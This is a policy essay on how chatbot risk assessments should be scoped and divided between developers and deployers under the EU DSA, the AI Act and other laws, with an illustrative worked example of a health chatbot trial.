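Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give two reasons why OpenAI's assessment might have to cover ordinary chat as well as search. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and even if it covers only search, ordinary chat could count as a "related system". They also argue that OpenAI cannot assess search properly without examining how it designed and trained the underlying model, which would reveal a good deal about chat too.

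There are reasons for doubt. Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging service, so the Commission sometimes regulates only part of an app. OpenAI's user figure covers only search. A conversation that doesn't use the web is hard to describe as a search of websites.

The case for including chat is strongest when one conversation contains both chat and search. Someone might ask about chest pain, get an answer from the model's memory, and then get a second answer based on a web search. An assessment that examined only the second answer could miss the advice that caused harm. The case is weaker for a long personal conversation with no search, even though emotional dependence is most likely to develop there. The Commission's list of risks to assess includes effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, which OpenAI could hardly judge from searches alone.

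Whether the designation covers ordinary chat also matters to outside researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that designation gives vetted researchers a right to request unpublished data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. If ordinary chat is not covered, OpenAI could refuse to share the conversations most useful for studying slow harm.

The July amendment to the AI Act connects it to the DSA. It makes the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems that are, or are built into, very large platforms and search engines. Its introductory text describes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties as the "first point of entry" for such systems. The same text allows regulators to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore describe a harmful pattern of use in its DSA assessment and object to the AI Office using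 that information in an AI Act case.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws require assessments of "systemic risk", but they use the term for different things.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to health, safety, rights or society, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The DSA does not define the term but lists kinds of harm, including illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and elections, and harm to minors or to physical and mental well-being. A service can cause these harms with very simple technology.

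Even a fairly weak model could power a chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers until they stop seeing their friends. That makes the risk hard to call specific to the most advanced capabilities, although a developer might have to consider it under harmful manipulation. The DSA plainly requires any designated service that includes such a chatbot to assess the risk. If a model can instead guide a novice through making a pathogen, the AI Act's rules for models apply even if only a few hundred businesses can use it, but the DSA's strictest rules apply only if the model is part of a very large service.

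A company can comply fully with one law without examining a risk that is serious under the other. OpenAI will have to use both laws' definitions for the same product.

### Outside the EU, and voluntary standards

The table compares the main duties in December 2026.

| Law or standard | Who assesses | At what moment | Must real use be considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from 2 December 2027) | The developer, or whoever changes the purpose | Before release, then throughout the system's life | Yes |
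| EU AI Act, fundamental rights (from 2 December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use | Yes, the deployer's own planned use, with updates |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (since 2 August 2025) | The model's developer | Before release, then continuously | Yes, but only for systemic risks |
| EU Digital Services Act (ChatGPT by January 2027) | The company running the service | Yearly, and before critical new functions | Yes |
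| UK Online Safety Act (since March 2025) | The company running the service | At the start, and before significant changes | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Companies offering high-impact AI, and developers of the largest models | Before offering it; for the largest models, throughout their life | Clearly only for the largest models |
| US federal testing (voluntary) | Government testers, with the developer's agreement | Usually before release | No |
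| California's frontier AI law (since 1 January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Before or at release | Mainly through reports of serious incidents |
| California's privacy regulations (since 1 January 2026) | The business using personal data | Before it starts a risky use | Yes, its own use, with updates |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary) | Any organisation that adopts it | Throughout the system's life | Recommended |

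The UK's Online Safety Act resembles the DSA, but its basic duties are not limited to services with a very large number of users. A company has to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, and the risks to children if they are likely to use it. The assessment must take account of who uses the service and how, and the company has to repeat it before any significant change to the design. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok is partly about whether X met that last requirement. The act covers services where users share content with each other and services that search the web, so a chatbot with neither function can fall outside it.

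South Korea's AI Basic Act includes hiring among its "high-impact" uses. A company that offers a high-impact product only has to make an effort to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before offering it. Developers of very large models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

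No general federal statute in the US requires developers to assess a chatbot before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The tests focus on dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which depend little on how most people use the model.

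California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. These are risks of extreme events, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, so bad medical advice given to one person at a time would not count.

The state's privacy regulations are more relevant to the job-applicant example. They require a covered business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone, including whether to hire them. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it soon after a material change. Businesses that were already using the technology this way when the regulations took effect have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. But the rule applies only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces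 human judgment. It might therefore not apply to an employer whose recruiter understood the chatbot's ranking, checked it against the CVs and had the authority to overrule it. In the EU, having such a recruiter would not change the chatbot's classification.

New York City takes a narrower approach that relies more on evidence from actual use. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, using records of real applicants where enough exist. A developer could not produce those records for a general chatbot before release, because no employer would have used it yet.

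ISO/IEC 42005 has the broadest scope of these documents, covering any AI system and any organisation, but the least legal force. It is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Following European harmonised standards or common specifications adopted by the Commission can create one. Delays to both are among the reasons the EU gave for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

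## How far should an assessment reach, and who should do each part?

An assessment should cover common or dangerous uses, including any harm they cause to people who never use the chatbot. It should continue for as long as the product is available. The developer should do most of the testing, because it can change the product and usually has the most money. Deployers should report what happens among their own users.

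People disagree about how to divide this work, mainly over whether rules should apply to the model or to what people do with it.

### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can judge most safety questions without knowing the setting. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals use emails to lure people to a harmful website or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The danger lies in the website, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails, which would also block honest businesses. Homework poses the same problem, since a model has no information about whether an essay question is somebody's assignment.

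They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email providers already scan messages and block known malicious links, whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which show much more about the user's intentions than a single request does.

Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the law. The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except the model's technical features, such as the computing power used to train it. Rules based on these features are easy to check, but the features are weak indicators of harm. Companies can also get around such rules. For example, EU law on genetically modified crops targets one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be as risky or riskier.

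Both teams allow exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe and clearly comes from the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They suggest that requiring image generators to block intimate images of real people might qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot detect whether the person in such an image consented, but they still consider refusing all nudes a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing all emails.

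Their argument works well for phishing but less well for some other harms. A developer can sometimes get the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking a user's identity or institution, so that a model could answer a verified researcher's risky question but refuse the same question from a stranger. These checks would take away some of users' privacy and could exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution.

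One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is also less convincing now. They argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor put overreliance on medical advice outside the scope of their essay and say that studying models makes sense there, so the essay is not an argument against testing models on health questions. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule does not help. That seems right, but it leaves open how to choose where each measure belongs.

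### The case for regulating developers

In 2023, the EU was still deciding whether its AI Act should cover the developers of general-purpose models. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued against exempting them. The AI Now Institute, which published the brief, counted more than 50 signatories.

Gebru and colleagues point to harms that begin in training. A model can leak private details from its training data or learn prejudices from it. Every product that other firms build on the model inherits these faults, and those firms usually cannot inspect the data. If the law covered only the finished products, the model's developer would profit from them while firms with less money and information were held responsible.

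The brief's strongest objection is to a draft clause that would have exempted developers from their duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. This would give developers good reason not to look for misuse. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Sarah Myers West, one of the brief's authors, acknowledged that regulating only application builders might give companies a kind of plausible deniability.

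The argument about money and information is convincing. The claim that only the developer can fix these harms goes too far, because a deployer can filter phone numbers out of answers even without knowing where they came from. Trying to fix every harm in the model can also damage good uses. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. A model trained to avoid racist language may be useless for finding them.

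### Dividing the work

Gebru and colleagues accept that deployers should be responsible for the setting in which they use a model. Other researchers have proposed more detailed ways to divide the work.

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, suggest three linked audits. A governance audit examines how the developer runs its projects and who is accountable. A model audit tests what the model can and cannot do before anyone adapts it. An application audit repeatedly checks a finished product for its effects over time. Each audit informs the others, so a fault in a hiring tool can lead auditors to re-examine the training data. The plan does not say who should do the auditing or how to make anyone act on the results, which are probably the hardest parts.

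Raman and colleagues focus on fairness and assign different tasks to developers and deployers. Developers should study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose which organisations they supply. Deployers should disclose who uses the product and for what, and test it in that setting. A developer's list of customers can reveal a harm that no single deployer would notice. If an employer, a university and a landlord all use the same model, it may wrongly give the same person a low rating three times.

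BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) identifies a practical difficulty with any such division. The organisations closest to a use are best placed to notice its risks, but many lack the skill or money to deal with them. BSR wants developers and deployers to share information and work together on fixes. When a remedy needs several companies, BSR wants one contact to coordinate the work, so that the injured person does not get sent from one company to the next. The difficulty is real, though BSR's emphasis on cooperation over penalties is unsurprising, because it is a business network whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

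Dividing an assessment among companies also matters less for the most popular chatbots. BSR notes that OpenAI fills nearly every role for ChatGPT, from supplying some of the data to offering the product to the public.

### Who can see a harm, and who can stop it?

The fairest way to divide the work is harm by harm. The table applies the same questions to five harms.

| Harm | Who can see it | Who can prevent it most easily | Main cost of prevention |
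|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats private details from its training data | The developer, by comparing answers with the data | The developer | Engineering time, with little loss to users |
| A criminal sends a phishing email | The email provider, which can check the link | The email provider, while the developer can ban repeat offenders | Some honest emails go to spam |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a real person | The developer in a test, and later the person in the image | The developer, by having the system refuse | The system also refuses some images that people agreed to |
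| A patient stays at home during an emergency | The family or a hospital | The developer, by having the chatbot ask better questions | Longer conversations and some needless trips to hospital |
| A recruiter's chatbot ranks a good applicant last | The employer, if it compares rankings with the full applications | The employer and the developer together | Time, and sensitive data about applicants |

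The table supports Narayanan and Kapoor on phishing. Leaked training data fits Gebru and colleagues' argument, and so do sexual images, because the developer can prevent them at a modest cost.

Medical advice and hiring are harder, because the people who see the harm usually cannot fix the model. A hospital may learn that a chatbot told a patient to wait, but only the developer can change how the chatbot responds to the next patient. An employer can stop using a chatbot that ranks people unfairly, but may not know why it did so. For these harms, the most important part of dividing the work is getting evidence to whoever can act on it.

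### An assessment that continues after release

An assessment built around this flow of evidence could work as follows.

1. List the uses and the people involved. The list should include third parties and foreseeable misuse, and can draw on logs from earlier products, public conversations and advice from people who might be harmed.
2. Rank the uses by how many people they affect and how badly. BSR also considers whether a remedy could restore the person to their earlier position, which puts a missed stroke well above a bad recipe. A use that could kill thousands of people stays near the top however rare it is.
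3. Name the evidence for each use. This means a test before release, a measurement afterwards, and a result that would make the developer delay or change the product.
4. Set the events that force a revision. A new feature should count, and so should a shift in the use mix or a cluster of similar incidents. A fixed date is a useful backstop if none of these happens.
5. Name who supplies each piece of evidence, and whom an injured person should contact.

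The developer should define the events in step 4 numerically before release. If the plan only mentions a "significant" shift in use, the developer can later decide that a shift was not significant.

Google researchers and outside experts have published a framework that covers part of this for health. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) start from "critical user journeys", each describing a kind of user, their goal and the steps they take. In one journey, a member of the public checks symptoms, and the main danger is that the chatbot fails to point out a warning sign. The researchers then evaluate the base model, the product and its use after release, combining exam-style questions, automated grading and expert review.

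The paper also explains why a company should not rely on complaints alone. People change how they ask questions as they get used to a model, so its performance can drift without anybody reporting a problem. The company should then use what it learns after release to shape the next version. The paper does not test whether its method prevents harm, but its user journeys are a good starting point for a list of health uses.

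### A worked example: health questions

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its general chatbot and expects it to have 10 million conversations a day, including 500,000 about health. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The company lists the main health uses. With help from doctors, it estimates how often each one involves an urgent problem.

| Use (illustrative figures) | Conversations a day | Share that are urgent | Urgent cases a day |
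|---|---|---|---|
| Adults checking their own symptoms | 150,000 | 2% | 3,000 |
| Parents checking a child's symptoms | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |
| Questions about medicines | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Understanding a diagnosis or test result | 200,000 | 0.2% | 400 |
| Fitness, diet and preparing for appointments | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

Understanding a diagnosis is the most common use but ranks fourth by number of urgent cases, so the company concentrates on adults checking their own symptoms.

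Before release, the company starts with simulated users who hold back details until the chatbot asks for them, a method that Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe. This addresses the known tendency of simulated users to volunteer too much information.

The company then runs a trial with 2,400 volunteers, since earlier research found that people can do badly even with a model that can give the right answer. It randomly assigns a third to their usual methods, such as a search engine, a third to the new version, and a third to the new version instructed to ask important questions first. Half of each group gets an urgent scenario and the other half a mild one.

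Doctors and developers agree on two conditions beforehand. Compared with usual methods, the chatbot must clearly reduce the share of people who wait when they need urgent care. It must also cause no more than ten needless emergency visits for each dangerous delay it prevents. The limit of ten is a value judgment, and the company should publish it with its reasons.

| Group (illustrative results) | Urgent case, but the person waits | Mild case, but the person goes to an emergency department |
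|---|---|---|
| Usual methods | 40% | 10% |
| New version | 38% | 11% |
| New version that asks questions first | 28% | 15% |

The new version on its own fails the first condition, because chance could easily explain a difference of 2 percentage points in groups this small. The version that asks questions looks much better, because its rate of dangerous delays is 12 points lower and its rate of needless visits is only 5 points higher.

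But mild cases are far more common in real life than in the trial. Of the 150,000 adults who check their symptoms each day, 3,000 have an urgent problem and 147,000 do not. If they behaved like the volunteers, the chatbot would affect them as follows:

delays prevented = 3,000 × 12% = 360 a day

needless visits added = 147,000 × 5% = 7,350 a day

That is about 20 needless visits for each delay prevented, twice the limit. So even when a trial accurately measures how people react, a developer that ignores the mix of uses can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

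The company rewrites the instruction so that the chatbot recommends emergency care less readily when it finds no warning signs. It then repeats the trial with about 4,000 mild cases in each group, because an increase of just 2.5 points in needless visits would exceed the limit. This time the increase is 1 point, and the chatbot prevents as many delays as before. The ratio falls to about four, so the company goes ahead.

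The company first releases the new version to 1% of users. In four weeks, about 42,000 adults check their symptoms with it, and roughly 840 of them have an urgent problem. The company asks a random sample of those who agree to be contacted what they did next and what a doctor found. This survey will miss some of the worst outcomes, because people who are seriously ill or have died do not answer, so the company also arranges for several hospitals to ask patients who arrived late whether a chatbot had told them to wait.

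Doctors also read a small sample of conversations, within whatever privacy limits apply. More than one doctor should rate each conversation, because Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

A clinic might also put the chatbot on its own website. The table shows what each party would then contribute.

| Party | Before release or first use | Afterwards |
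|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trial results, known weaknesses and the languages it tested | Figures on use, error rates, and notice of changes to the model or its instructions |
| Clinic | Who its patients are and which services they can reach | Complaints, near misses and unexpected uses |
| Hospitals | Realistic cases for the trial | Reports of patients who delayed care on a chatbot's advice |
| Outside researchers | A repeat of part of the trial | Checks on a sample of the developer's figures |
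| Patients | Nothing | Answers to follow-up questions, if they agree |

**The first revision.** The company has committed to revising the assessment if any of these things happens:

- It adds a feature that changes what people can ask, such as reading photographs of a rash.
- The number of conversations for any use on the list rises by half and stays there for two weeks.
- It receives three credible reports of the same kind of serious harm within 30 days, or one report of a death.
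- Six months pass without a revision.

In the third month, winter infections double the number of parents asking about a child's symptoms, from 40,000 to 80,000 a day. If the rate of urgent problems stays the same, 2,400 of these cases a day are urgent, almost as many as among adults asking for themselves. The company can learn little about these conversations from its trial, because the volunteers were imagining their own symptoms, while a parent has to describe the symptoms of a baby who cannot say where it hurts.

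Within days, the company temporarily changes the chatbot so that it asks for the child's age first and recommends urgent medical advice for a fever in a baby under three months. It then runs a new trial with parents, updates its ranking, and tells the clinic what has changed. It also records that the original assessment should have tested parents separately, since they were already second on the list.

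The shift in use was enough to start this revision, even without a report of an injured child. A developer can measure that shift from its logs without knowing how any individual case turned out.

### Would the list of uses ever end?

An assessment only needs to cover kinds of use, not every possible conversation. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so a list of conversations would be endless. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call the number of health interactions "factorially infinite". The assessment can also examine some kinds of use in more depth than others. Those at the top of the ranking get trials with people, those in the middle get cheaper tests, and the rest are grouped as "other".

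The developer should still look inside that last category. If a new kind of use makes up 0.1% of all conversations, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example, but one example might not be enough for a reviewer to recognise the use as new.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another way to keep the scope manageable: assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A developer need not worry much about a chatbot repeating first-aid advice found on any health website. But the comparison can hide harm if every company measures its new model against an equally harmful competitor. It makes more sense to compare a health chatbot with what patients would otherwise have used, as the trial above does.

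Some effects, such as many people's writing becoming more alike, still won't fit on the list. Governments and independent researchers are better placed to study such effects across many products.

### Can small deployers afford it?

A clinic with two doctors cannot run a trial with thousands of volunteers and should not have to. The developer can run the trial once and share the results with every clinic that uses the chatbot. Paying 8,000 volunteers £2.25 each, as in an earlier medical experiment, would cost £18,000. Staff time would cost more, but a large developer could easily afford both.

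The clinic could write its own part in a page or two, covering who its patients are, which of them the developer's trial left out, who reads complaints, and when to switch the chatbot off. BSR similarly suggests that small companies supplying training data could use simple checklists while larger ones do more detailed checks. Raman and colleagues also want to avoid overloading firms with few resources. They propose that a developer without the money for fairness research disclose enough for outsiders to do it instead.

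Every deployer, whatever its size, should still do a minimum amount of assessment that depends on the danger. A missed emergency can kill a patient at a small clinic as easily as at a large hospital. A clinic that cannot spare anyone to read complaints should not put a chatbot in charge of advising patients.

This arrangement depends on the developer cooperating. A small clinic has little power to demand trial results from a large AI company, the imbalance that worried Gebru and colleagues. The law may have to require developers to share these results.

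### Would it become paperwork?

A company could easily produce plenty of assessment documents and still miss an important risk. Gebru and colleagues warn against a "superficial checkbox exercise" based on a few narrow tests, and Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. X, for example, published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok.

An assessment is more likely to be useful if it can change a decision. In the health example, the developer had to rewrite its instruction because it had set a limit on needless visits before seeing the results. If an assessment lists twenty risks but no result that would delay the release, a reader can fairly assume the company was going to release the product anyway.

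Predictions also make an assessment easier to check. The company could publish how many dangerous delays it expects and later report how many it found. If it keeps underestimating harm, regulators and customers can trust its next forecast less.

Companies also have a reason not to search thoroughly for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds a misuse it cannot prevent has to admit to releasing the product anyway. They recommend that outsiders lead this kind of testing. But outsiders who rely on the developer for access and money may also hesitate to report bad news. Public funding and a legal right to publish would help.

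None of this would stop a company from choosing limits it knows it will meet. A regulator or outside expert has to judge whether the limits are reasonable, and that takes knowledge of the particular use. A doctor can tell whether ten needless visits for each delay is reasonable, but may not be able to judge a limit for hiring.

### Does "it depends on use" become an excuse to blame users?

A developer can be responsible for a harm even when it depends on what users do. Carmakers have to fit seat belts, although drivers cause most car crashes. A company can misuse the idea that harm depends on use to shift responsibility away from itself, as X did when it responded to the abuse of Grok mainly by threatening to punish users.

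BSR assigns responsibility more precisely, using the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. A company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products. BSR expects that users and deployers will most often be the ones who cause harm with generative AI. But a developer contributes if it makes the harm possible and fails to take adequate precautions against a foreseeable risk. BSR's example is a general-purpose image app with no safeguards against making nude pictures of real people. A company that contributes to a harm has to help put it right, even if a user typed the request.

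Under this scheme, a developer that takes adequate precautions will usually have only a direct link to any harm that still occurs, and so has no duty to provide a remedy. If the user who caused the harm is anonymous or has no money, the victim may get nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but they say no legal tool exists to enforce this.

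For honest mistakes, it helps to ask how many people make the same one. If a chatbot clearly tells someone to call an ambulance and they ignore it, there may be little more that the developer could have done. But in the medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read, about half the users left important information out of their first message. When a mistake is that common, the developer should expect it and have the chatbot ask for the missing information.
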